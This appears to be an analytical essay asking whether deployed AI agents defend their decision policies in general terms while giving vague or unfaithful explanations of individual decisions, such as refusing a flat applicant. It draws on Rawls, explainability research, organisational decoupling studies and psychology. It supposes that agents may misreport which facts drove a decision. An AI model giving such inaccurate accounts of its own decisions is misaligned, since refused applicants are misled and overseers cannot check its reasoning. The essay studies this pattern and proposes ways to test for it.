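# Will Deployed AI Agents Justify Policies in General While Evading Case-Specific Explanation?

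## What is the difference between justifying a policy and explaining a decision?

An organisation that refuses someone a loan, a flat or a benefit may have to account for both its general rule and its decision about that person. A policy-level justification sets out why a rule or system is reasonable in general. A case-specific explanation identifies which facts about the person produced the decision and what would have changed it. Organisations often defend their rules well but explain individual decisions badly. AI agents now make or prepare some of these decisions, and they may have the same weakness. These agents are systems built on a language model that take actions or decisions in several steps with little human input.

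Take an invented case. A landlord lets an AI agent screen applications for a flat. One applicant has a net income of 2,400 euros a month, has spent 14 months in the same job and has missed one phone bill. The agent refuses her, and she asks why. It could send any of these replies:

- Screening protects the owner and the other tenants from the cost of unpaid rent. Every applicant faces the same checks on income, employment and payment history, which is fairer than going by impressions.
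- Her application did not meet the landlord's criteria.
- The missed phone bill decided it. Her income was high enough and did not count against her. With the same income, the same job and no missed bill, the agent would have accepted her.

All three replies could be true. The reply about fairness is a decent policy-level justification. The reply about criteria is a generic reason, because it would fit any other refused applicant equally well. Only the reply about the phone bill helps her respond. She can show that the phone company made a mistake or offer a guarantor, and she can stop worrying about her salary. That reply is also the easiest of the three to expose if it is false. A sceptic could run a counterfactual test, deleting the missed bill from her file and rerunning the decision to see whether she is still refused. The same test would not show whether the reply about fairness is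 true.

### Practices and the acts within them

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. By a practice he meant an activity whose rules define its offices, moves, penalties and defences, such as a trial or a game of baseball. In his example, a son asks why J went to jail yesterday, and his father answers that J robbed a bank and that a court tried him and found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put each other in jail at all, the father would have talked about protecting good people from bad people. Rawls associates the first answer with the judge, who looks back at what J did, and the second with the legislator, who looks ahead to what the institution will do for society.

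Neither answer can replace the other. A son who asks about J and is told that prisons let everyone sleep in peace learns nothing about J. Similarly, the applicant who is told that screening keeps the rent paid learns little about the decision on their own application.

Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism, the view that good consequences for everyone are what make things right, against the charge that it would permit hanging an innocent man whenever that deterred enough crime. He answered that consequences can justify the institution of punishment, but only guilt can justify punishing a particular person. Someone acting within a practice may not set aside its rules by appealing to the general good. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because four would be best on this occasion, we would assume he was joking. Similarly, someone who breaks a promise because breaking it was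 best on the whole has not understood what a promise is.

Rawls also held that a person whose act is challenged can only refer to the rules. The father's answer shows why this does not license the landlord to leave out the facts of the case: the father relies on both the law and the fact that brought J under it. "We refuse anyone who has missed a bill, and you missed one" has the same form and, if true, is a perfectly good case-specific explanation. "Did not meet our criteria" refers to the rule but omits the fact.

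A decision is harder to explain by citing a rule when the rule does not settle the outcome. Rawls contrasted the rules of a practice with rules of thumb, which summarise past decisions and which a decision-maker may set aside when a case looks unusual. He thought some rules fit the first description and some the second. An instruction such as "prefer reliable tenants" is much closer to a rule of thumb than to three strikes. It leaves the agent discretion to choose among the outcomes the rules permit, so explaining why this applicant lost also requires an account of how the agent used that discretion.

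A deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its instructions, also cannot defend the system in general while leaving out the agent's discretion. Rawls imagined an institution called "telishment", whose officials may stage the trial of an innocent person during a crime wave if they think society would gain. A single such trial can look useful, but the institution is very hard to defend because nobody can check the officials and citizens cannot tell whether a convict did anything. A justification of a screening policy must likewise cover the practice as it actually runs. If the agent turns people away over a single phone bill, a defence of "checking payment history" does not yet justify that practice.

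### Reasons that justify and reasons that moved the decision

Rawls distinguishes the general from the particular. A separate distinction, between good reasons and actual ones, applies to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, for which somebody in fact acts. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will help reduce child obesity. But it may actually impose the tax because several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar alternatives.

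An account can therefore be entirely about the applicant and still mislead her. Suppose one missed bill is an acceptable ground for refusal, but the agent would have refused her anyway because her file arrived after it had filled its shortlist. If the agent cites the bill, it gives a legitimate reason for refusal but explains its decision incorrectly. A faithful explanation has to name the factors that actually drove the decision.

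Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that the leading tools for explaining opaque models fail this test by design. Their main target is LIME, a program that explains a model's output without opening the model up. LIME takes the opaque model *f* and a single case *x*, and looks for a simple model *g* that behaves like *f* for cases near *x*. It picks the *g* that minimises

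L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where π sets how much each neighbouring case counts, L measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood, and Ω grows with the complexity of *g*. The applicant then hears about the weights in *g*, although *f* made the decision. SHAP, the other popular tool, credits each input with an average contribution to the result, and Babic and Cohen think it has the same defect.

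Their example is an imaginary law school that admits students on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A small neural network draws a curved boundary between admission and rejection, and the explanation approximates that curve with a straight line. The two nearly coincide around an LSAT score of 165, but at 175 the line suggests that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, while the network requires at least 3.4. Drawing a separate line for each student does not solve the problem, because the line that accounts for one student's result gets another's wrong. Two students who compare the explanations they received can therefore find that the school did not apply the rule it gave them.

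Their story of a parole clerk shows the swap most plainly. A prisoner asks why the judge turned down his parole. The clerk doesn't know, but he notices from the morning's decisions that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, so he tells the prisoner that he lacked one. The missing diploma could justify a refusal, but nothing suggests that it motivated the judge, who on other days released people without one. The prisoner asked for the motivating reason, and the clerk gave him at best a justifying one. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, the T-shirts would have fit the data equally well, and the clerk could have ruled them out only by using background knowledge about judges.

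As Babic and Cohen describe her view, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield holds that a bank owes a refused borrower a legitimate reason, such as low income or a short work history, even if a different reason tipped the model's decision. They reject this view because people plan by the reasons they receive. In their example, a pilot slows down because of thick cloud but tells the pilot behind that the distance between them had grown too large. That reason is respectable, but it may lead to a crash the next time the cloud thickens, because the second pilot won't expect the first to slow down. They also describe a judge who cites lack of remorse to justify harsher sentences for Black defendants but never raises it with white ones. Each sentence has an acceptable justification, so nobody who reviews the cases one at a time will see the discrimination.

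Babic and Cohen have since moved somewhat closer to Hadfield's position. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) accept that we cannot discover the motivating reasons of large, complex models, and conclude that a right to a justification matters more than a right to an explanation. They imagine a queue for kidneys in which an algorithm has placed fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty younger Black patients in good health. A list of the model's weights would do little to help the Black patient at number 57, who needs to know whether anyone can defend that order.

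The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about power. She argues that telling people what to change helps them succeed on the system's terms, but also gives whoever runs the system power over how they live. A parent who wants her child back will follow almost any advice the algorithm produces, whether or not it makes sense to her. Pamuk would rather have officials justify what a system optimises and how it distributes benefits and burdens. One of her examples is an AI tool that the US State Department began using in March 2025 to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. According to reports, 1,400 visas were revoked in the first month and a half. Officials first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later a criminal-records check, but gave no specifics. They did not explain the individual decisions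 or how the tool contributed to them.

These are good arguments against relying on case-specific explanations alone, and they bear on a choice lawyers also face, between a right to an account of the system and a right to an account of the decision. But they do not show that justifying a policy can replace explaining a decision. A landlord with an excellent screening policy may still have refused an applicant over a phone bill that belonged to the previous tenant at her address, and defending the policy will not reveal that mistake. Pamuk's opposite worry is just as real. An agent could send every applicant a fluent personal reason while nobody examines the rule those refusals add up to.

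Babic and Cohen's 2023 argument is about separate programs that explain scoring models, and a language model that gives an account of its own decision works differently. Nicholson Price, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2025, extended the worry to chatbots. He wrote that users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but trusting the reply "is another matter". His suspicion is reasonable, and experiments are needed to find out how far it holds.

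### Where AI agents decide about people

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A deployer turns it into an agent by connecting it to email, records and other software and giving it a task, which the model then carries out by choosing one step at a time. The landlord's agent would open the application, order a credit report, compare both with its instructions, decide, and write the letter. Older screening software only produced a score, and a clerk or a template supplied the letter, whereas the agent both makes the decision and writes the account of it.

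AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Such a bank can defend, in good faith, a lending policy that no longer describes how it lends. Sociologists call a lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling.

A dispute over an AI agent's decision has already arisen in housing. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) relays a local broadcaster's report on a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent. She received emails, signed in the name of the apartment complex, agreeing that she could pay on November 30. Days later she received an eviction notice. By her account, the leasing office then told her that its AI agent had written the emails and had granted the extension by mistake. "By mistake" is also a generic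 reason, because it would fit any decision the landlord regretted. It leaves open what in her file or in the agent's instructions led the agent to agree.

### What would count as the pattern

The suspicion about AI agents can now be stated in a testable form. The claim is that an agent will give a clear and sensible account of the screening policy but a poor account of the decision about the applicant with 2,400 euros a month, and that this gap will persist or widen when someone has to answer for the decision, for example because the applicant has complained or a regulator has written.

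A detailed explanation can be worse than a vague one. If a letter confidently blames the applicant's income when the phone bill decided the matter, it is worse than "did not meet our criteria", because she will act on it. The condition about having to answer is there because many systems give short replies by default. An agent that first sends a generic reason, then names the phone bill as soon as she objects, is only being brief. It would be showing the pattern if it answered her objection with more about the fairness of screening and nothing about the bill. A single bad letter proves little either way. Testing for the pattern requires asking the same agent both questions across many cases, with an independent way of knowing which facts decided them.

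Three different causes could produce such a gap, separately or together:

- Inability. The agent has no reliable access to what drove its decision, so it does what the parole clerk did and offers something plausible.
- Instruction by the deployer. The agent could name the phone bill, but the landlord has told it not to discuss individual refusals, perhaps for fear of disputes or of applicants who learn to game the checks.
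- A tendency learned in training. The company that built the model rewarded smooth, general, cautious answers, and the habit now appears whatever the landlord wants.

The applicant can't tell these causes apart, since the same letter arrives in each case, but testing should distinguish them. If the landlord's instruction is the cause, the gap should close once the landlord deletes it. If the cause is a learned tendency, the gap should persist when other deployers use the model, and should appear even in cases simple enough for the model to explain correctly. If the cause is inability, an agent told to be as specific as possible would comply, but its specific answers would fail the counterfactual test.

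## Why do organisations say one thing and do another?

Organisations separated their policies from their daily decisions long before they had AI agents. Sociologists call this decoupling, and their standard explanation doesn't require anybody to lie. Meyer and Rowan (1977) developed it in *Institutionalized Organizations* after studying schools, and most later research on decoupling starts from their essay.

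### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Meyer and Rowan begin with formal structure, an organisation's blueprint of departments, posts, programmes and policies. Researchers who studied actual workplaces kept finding staff who broke the rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspection systems too vague to guide the work. These findings challenged the usual view at the time, which was that organisations have formal structures to coordinate work, and that well-coordinated organisations outcompete the others. If formal structure doesn't coordinate the work, organisations must have some other reason to keep it.

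Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. Laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' idea of negligence all help define what a proper organisation should have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they improve results, though a myth in this sense may be true. A company that hires economists may get forecasts that nobody reads or believes, but the forecasts still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they were prudent. Job applicants and public agencies are more willing to trust a firm's hiring if it includes an equal opportunity programme or a personality test. With such structures, an organisation can account for itself in a way that protects it from questions about its conduct.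 On this view, much of a policy's value to the organisation comes from the policy-level justification that accompanies it.

Organisations run into difficulty when they apply these general expectations to individual cases. A compulsory curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. Different outsiders also expect different things, so an organisation that tries to please them all ends up with contradictory rules.

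Meyer and Rowan consider four ways an organisation could respond when expectations conflict with its work, and they find a problem with each. An organisation that ignores the expectations loses support. If it follows them rigidly, the work suffers and people notice. If it admits that its policy does not fit the work, it undermines its own legitimacy. If it promises reform, it concedes that its present arrangements are unsound.

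So the organisation keeps the policy and lets the work depart from it. Managers delegate to professionals and supervise them loosely. They set goals that are vague or that describe an activity instead of a result. A hospital's goal, for example, is to treat patients, which is easier to guarantee than curing them. Managers also avoid collecting figures on how well the work is going. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence. Meyer and Rowan do not consider the arrangement fraudulent, and they note that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things work.

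But good faith lasts only if nobody inspects the organisation too closely, so Meyer and Rowan predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders. Close inspection puts any difference between policy and practice on public record. Outsiders often cooperate, since accrediting bodies and boards of trustees find it easier to accept a credential than to check the work behind it.

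### Why a single case is a threat

Meyer and Rowan wrote about inspectors and evaluators, but their argument extends to letters to refused applicants, because explaining a decision amounts to a small inspection. Before the landlord can tell the applicant that one missed phone bill decided the matter, somebody has to find out what happened in her case and write it down. She can then dispute the bill or compare her case with that of a neighbour who missed two bills and got a flat, and the next applicant can hold the landlord to the same standard. Any of these steps could reveal that the landlord does not follow the stated rule about payment history.

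Restating a policy is safer for an organisation than explaining a particular decision. It requires no knowledge of the case file, and a single file is unlikely to contradict it. It also repeats the account that won people's trust. An organisation can therefore explain its rules well and its decisions badly even if nobody in it chose to be evasive.

The theory does not predict decoupling everywhere. Meyer and Rowan place organisations on a continuum by how easily others can judge what they produce. A carmaker has to keep its practice fairly close to its promises because customers and governments can inspect every car that leaves the factory. Schools have more room to diverge because nobody can inspect a high-school graduate in the same way. The essay illustrates its propositions but does not test them, so it leaves open how often decoupling happens and which organisations do it most.

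### Buyback plans that companies did not carry out

Some of the best data on this comes from share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares. A buyback returns to investors cash that managers might otherwise spend on expansion or perks. In the late 1980s, American companies were under pressure to show that they kept their executives in check, and adopting a buyback plan was a popular way to do so. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) followed 412 large and medium-sized companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. A plan specifies how many shares the company may buy but not when, so a company that has bought none has not visibly broken a promise.

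For each year a plan was open, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares the company bought by the number available under the plan. The average was 9 per cent. At that pace, a company would have bought less than half of the available shares after five years.

They then looked at how the companies that bought least differed from the rest. Companies carried out less of their plans if they had more powerful chief executives or shared directors with firms that had neglected their own buybacks. The measure of a chief executive's power over the board combined how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined later, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Many companies had earlier adopted long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests, but 54 per cent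 of those plans never granted a share. Companies that had left an incentive plan unused were also more likely to leave a buyback plan unused.

These effects are real but small. In the main model, an increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power was associated with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, compared with the average of 9. Power helps predict whether a company will buy more or less, but it does not explain why most plans stalled.

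A stalled plan may also have been sincere. In *Study: Some Stock Repurchase Plans Just Empty Promises* (2009), the finance professor David Ikenberry accepted that some companies announce buybacks they never intend to pursue, but said that this is rare and that most programmes have sound economic motives. This is compatible with the figures above, since Westphal and Zajac measured what companies bought, not what they intended. They acknowledge that a lawsuit or a price war could interrupt a buyback, but argue that such events should be equally likely at companies with weak and strong chief executives, and so cannot explain the difference between the two.

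Investors generally didn't punish companies for the gap between what they said and what they did, even though investors had money at stake. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) analysed more than 400 companies over ten years and found that shareholders could react favourably to governance measures that were only symbolic, and that those measures deterred more substantive reforms. Shared beliefs seem to matter here as much as information. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, when ideas about good corporate practice changed. In the 2001 study, companies with more institutional investors, the shareholders best placed to check, if anything carried out less of their plans.

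### Talk as a substitute, and compliance as a symbol

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further than Meyer and Rowan, who describe policy and practice as loosely connected, and argued that the two can be inversely connected. An organisation that faces incompatible demands can satisfy one group with talk and another with action, using the talk to compensate for doing the opposite. A landlord criticised for harsh refusals might publish a generous statement on fairness, satisfy the critics, and find it easier to go on refusing. If Brunsson is right, an eloquent defence of a rule is weak evidence of how anyone applies it, and may even be a sign that practice contradicts it.

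Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, found a similar arrangement in employers' responses to American civil rights law. In her 1992 account, the law was ambiguous about what compliance required, and employers responded by creating visible structures such as equal opportunity offices and written rules. These showed attention to the law while managers kept most of their control over hiring. Westphal and Zajac recount an earlier case by Edelman and colleagues, in which an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving discretion over whom the college hired and promoted. Such an employer can truthfully say that it has a policy, an office and a procedure without explaining to a rejected candidate why she was not hired.

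### Policies that people carry out and that still fail

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that organisations now face so much pressure to be transparent and accountable that they often do implement their policies, but the policies fail to achieve their purpose. They call this means–ends decoupling, and consider it more common and more consequential today than the policy–practice decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. They expect it where the relationship between an activity and its result is hard to see. Organisations in that position grow more complex, constantly reform themselves and divert resources from their core goals.

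Monitoring can replace a gap between policy and practice with a gap between practice and goals. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes organisations that first adopt a policy for show and then, under closer scrutiny, put real effort into it without reaching the goal. One example is the British police, who introduced part-time working but got only a marginal increase in part-time posts.

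*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) follows a development charity under the pseudonym TDO. Donors wanted proof that the charity managed its money rationally, so its British head office introduced a count of beneficiaries. The Asian office took the count seriously. It dropped advocacy, whose beneficiaries are hard to count, and repeated old projects that would add a few thousand people to the total. It built more toilets, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. The director for Asia admitted that the books showed a success but the staff considered it a failure.

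An organisation can also follow a rule about explanations without achieving the rule's purpose. Suppose a regulator requires landlords to give reasons, and a landlord's agent sends every refused applicant a letter naming two or three facts from her file. Policy and practice match, and an auditor who counts letters will be satisfied. But the letters fail their purpose if the facts in them did not drive the decisions, and an inspector can discover that only by testing the letters' content.

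### Honest gaps and closing gaps

Decoupling can be unintentional, so a gap between what an organisation says and what it does is weak evidence of anyone's motive. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, some gaps were intentional and others emerged without anyone planning them.

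A gap can also be useful. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse, and a rule that fits a case badly is sometimes best left alone. Ramoglou and colleagues go as far as to say that policymakers often want only ceremonial compliance, and that the damage comes when people miss the hint and take a ritual literally. This is a fair defence of departing from a rule, but it is a poor defence of silence about having done so. A caseworker who bends a rule for good reason can still say which fact made her bend it. (How often front-line officials do say so is a separate question.)

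Gaps between policy and practice do not always last. Hallett (2010), in *The Myth Incarnate*, observed an urban elementary school where teachers had long run their classrooms as they saw fit, regardless of the official policy on accountability. Then a new principal began to enforce the policy. Hallett calls this recoupling, and it caused turmoil in which teachers lost their sense of how to do their jobs and then organised against her. The episode supports Meyer and Rowan's view that close inspection is disruptive, but it also shows that a determined manager can impose it.

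András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a quieter way for decoupling to erode, based on a long case study of a government agency in a post-Communist country. The agency adopted a modern budgeting system under outside pressure but went on allocating money much as before. To keep up appearances, it had to recruit people who understood the new system, and these people believed in it. As they gained numbers and influence, the agency came to budget by the rules it had adopted for show. The school and the agency are single cases, so they show that decoupling can erode but not how often it does.

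### What companies do with their AI principles

Researchers have applied the same theory to AI, though so far they have studied organisations' principles and not what their agents tell people. Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed research on why so many organisations struggle to put responsible AI into practice, despite good progress on frameworks, methods and tools. He found that both kinds of decoupling help explain it, as some organisations adopt a responsible AI policy but do not implement it, and others implement it without achieving what they intended. Much depends on the practitioners who build and manage the systems, since they can push for change or protect the existing way of working.

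Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, doubt that "gap" is the right word. They point out that most research has looked at commercial technology firms, where profit or weak authority can plausibly explain why practice falls short. To study a field where almost everyone is committed to the purpose, they interviewed 14 people who build, use or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. The interviewees often held sincere ethical commitments, but their profession, role and institution shaped which problems they recognised as ethical and which of those were addressed in the design.

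Choices about data are a good example, because developers tend to treat them as purely technical. Some systems look for signs of trafficking in online escort advertisements, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Proposed signs of forced labour also appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A team can sincerely hold a principle against harming vulnerable people, but its choice of indicator determines whether the system follows that principle in practice. If the team then justifies the system by its principles, it will leave out the indicator, even though nobody has set a principle aside.

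Fourteen interviews, several of them arranged through referrals, cannot show how common this is. Do-Ngoc and Carmel also deliberately looked outside the commercial firms, so their findings do not refute the simpler explanation for those firms. They do describe another way the gap can arise, among people with no wish to hide anything.

### Conditions that predict decoupling

These studies suggest several conditions under which practice is likely to diverge from policy. The conditions all come from human organisations, and it is unclear whether they apply to AI agents, but an outsider could check whether most of them hold for a particular agent and its deployer.

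- Outsiders reward the policy itself. Shareholders approved of incentive plans that never paid out. A deployer is in a similar position if it wins customers or regulatory approval on the strength of general statements about its agent.
- The rule is general and the cases vary, or several demands conflict. An instruction to prefer reliable tenants, fill flats quickly and treat everybody alike will produce decisions that no single statement of policy describes.
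- Results are hard to judge. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, expects means–ends decoupling especially where practices, causes and performance are all hard to observe. Screening tenants is such a field, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have paid.
- Nobody examines individual decisions. The thing to look for is a person who regularly compares the reasons an agent gave with the file and with similar cases, and who has the authority to act on a mismatch. Stored logs that nobody reads do not count.
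- The people who would lose discretion control the check. Powerful chief executives faced friendly boards. A deployer that chooses its own auditor, or tells the agent what it may disclose about refusals, has comparable power.
- The organisation adopted the policy late. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to mean it, while later ones may have been seeking legitimacy. They also found more decoupling in companies that had been performing poorly.
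- Decoupling has worked before, for the organisation or for others it knows. Directors carried the experience from one company's board to another's. For an agent the nearest equivalent is its training, if that rewarded general answers over specific ones.
- Nobody inside is both committed to the policy and able to enforce it. In the school it took a new principal to close the gap, and in the budgeting agency a new generation of staff. A deployer that has handed both the decisions and the letters to an agent may have no such person left.

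## How well do human officials explain individual decisions?

Even when an organisation prefers to stay vague, someone has to decide each case and write the letter, and until recently that was nearly always a person, such as a caseworker or counter clerk. People who complain that AI agents explain individual decisions badly may assume that these officials do it better, but research on officials and on human judgement only partly supports that.

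### Too many cases and too little guidance

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucracy" in 1969 and later wrote the standard book on it. A street-level bureaucrat is a front-line official, such as a caseworker or police officer, who applies rules to individuals. Lipsky described these officials as having conflicting goals and too little time for their clients. A welfare office, for example, should pay quickly but also catch fraud, and it should treat everyone alike while responding to each person's circumstances. Its managers can rarely tell whether a particular decision was right, and its clients usually have nowhere else to go.

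No caseworker in that position can give every case the attention the policy promises. She copes by sorting clients into familiar types, letting long waits discourage some of them, and spending her time on the cases most likely to succeed. Lipsky argues that caseworkers' routines and coping devices "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

Writing more rules does not remove officials' discretion. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2018), he reports that the directives reaching front-line staff were often vague, ambiguous and conflicting. He writes that officials have to interpret these directives, compromise between competing values and decide who gets scarce resources first. Citing such a directive therefore explains little about a particular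 decision.

Small choices of this kind add up. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, point out that police officers who ignore drivers just over the speed limit have in effect raised the limit. A fitted policy estimated from the officers' tickets would differ from the stated policy on the sign. They also describe an instructor who lets students skip a course's prerequisites if they ask. The instructor could probably explain each waiver well. But women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so the waivers together can favour men, and nobody would notice this from the individual explanations.

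### Files written for a reviewer

When officials do record their reasons, they often write them for whoever might check the file. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described this in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He and his colleagues searched the records of an outpatient psychiatric clinic in Los Angeles to learn how it chose which applicants to treat, but the records were full of gaps. Garfinkel concluded that staff had little reason to record how they selected patients. They kept the files so that, if asked later, they could show that the clinic had dealt with a patient properly.

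In the same book, Garfinkel discusses jurors who told interviewers how they had reached their verdicts. Their accounts sounded like textbook descriptions of careful deliberation, but Garfinkel came to think that many jurors had decided first and only then worked out what made the decision correct.

A caseworker acting in good faith may make a decision based on a conversation, then fill in the form with the facts it has boxes for. Those facts may be true and sufficient to justify the decision. But a supervisor who reads the file can judge only whether the stated reasons would support the decision, not whether the caseworker actually relied on them.

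Software can make the file an even poorer guide to an official's reasoning. *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, by Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller, describes documentation in a public employment service as collaborative work, drawing on a workshop with 35 caseworkers and interviews with five job-placement specialists. A file that several people contribute to may not record how any one of them reasoned.

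*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports on two years of ethnographic research at an agency where caseworkers gathered information about families and entered it into algorithms. When the tools worked badly, caseworkers had to do extra repair work, and their decisions became less consistent. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the law required caseworkers to use these tools even though they had no statistical training. The tools helped decide where to place foster children, how much to pay their carers, and whether a child was at risk of sex trafficking. A caseworker can truthfully give a tool's score as her reason for a decision but may be unable to tell a family which facts produced it.

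### What people know about their own reasons

Even an official who wants to give her real reasons may not know them. A classic paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), reviewed experiments where people's accounts of their own behaviour did not match its causes. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly all said no.

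Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, comes closer to an official's work. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and then rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied the file between participants. In some versions she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, or had spilled coffee during her interview. Comparing the ratings showed how much each fact had affected them, as a counterfactual test would.

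Participants also reported how much each fact had influenced them. For most of the qualities, these reports had little to do with the measured effects, but they closely resembled the guesses of people who had only been told which facts the file contained. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain their judgements by consulting a shared theory of what would plausibly influence someone. Participants were accurate about one quality, intelligence, where the shared theory was right that a good academic record would raise the ratings.

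This suggests that officials will explain a decision best when its cause was obvious and respectable, and worse when the cause was unexpected, such as the order of the files on the desk, or something they would be ashamed of, such as a reaction to the applicant's accent. Refused applicants have the most to gain from an explanation when the cause was unexpected or shameful.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had concluded too much. Each participant had seen only one version of the materials, so none could make the comparison between groups that revealed the effect of the spilled coffee. This is a fair objection to the broad claim that people have no access to their own thinking. It is less help to the refused applicant, who wants to know whether the outcome would have been different without the coffee, which the participants could not report.

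Choice blindness experiments show that people will also explain decisions they never made. In the first, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for the choice, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had.

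These experiments are a much better guide to decisions that rest on an overall impression, such as whether a tenant seems reliable, than to decisions in a benefits office. The participants chose between strangers' faces, with no rule to apply, no file to consult and no consequences. An official who turns down a claim because the claimant earns more than the legal limit can name the reason, and others can check it.

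### Rerunning a program and holding a person to their word

Some philosophers conclude from this evidence that people should stop demanding more of machines than of each other. They argue that human decision-makers often invent their reasons after deciding, and that society accepts those reasons anyway, so it should also accept reasons of similar quality from a machine. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and attributes versions of it to John Zerilli and colleagues and to Cameron Buckner.

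The economists Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can be easier to question than people. Suppose a manager rejects a woman for a job and she suspects that her sex was the reason. Nobody can put the manager back in the same state of mind, hand over the same file with a man's name on it, and see what happens. The manager can only say what they would have done, and may be lying or mistaken. With an algorithm, an investigator can change the name and run the decision again.

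They attach an important condition to this. Somebody must have kept the model, the data that trained it and a record of what its designers told it to predict, and the investigator must have access to all of them. A rejected applicant normally has none of these. The advantage therefore belongs to auditors and courts, and only where the law makes organisations keep and hand over the materials. (How to run such a test on an AI agent is a later question.)

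Peters replies to the equal opacity argument that people tend to act consistently with the reasons they have given. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of work experience also commits herself to that standard. If she then hires somebody with no experience, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she will tend to give experience real weight from then on. Her stated reason can therefore become an accurate guide to her later decisions, even if it was inaccurate when she gave it.

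Some of the choice blindness research supports him. In follow-up studies, participants who chose again between the same two faces kept picking the one they had been tricked into defending. Another experiment misled people about their own answers to a policy question. Many accepted the false answer as their own, and their views were still shifted toward it a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

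The output of the explanation tools that Peters has in mind, such as LIME, has no effect on what the model does next. Peters imagines a system for predicting reoffending that relies on ethnicity, which is correlated with age in the records. An explanation tool might wrongly attribute a prediction to age. That explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas a judge who gave the same explanation might start to pay attention to age.

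Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than machine decisions, and he acknowledges that he knows of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. He takes the rarity of accusations of inconsistency as evidence that people mostly live up to their stated reasons. This inference looks weak because an accuser needs to know about several decisions. Someone who has received a single letter, unlike a colleague on a hiring panel, knows about only one.

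Peters's mechanism also doesn't help the person who asked for the explanation, because it only changes later decisions. Suppose the landlord's old letting clerk had turned down the applicant on a hunch, blamed her missed phone bill, and from then on refused everybody with a missed bill. The missed bill would explain the later refusals but not hers. Peters therefore gives us grounds for predicting the clerk's next decision, but to find out what decided her case we could use the method Kleinberg and his colleagues offer.

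### Where discretion goes when software decides

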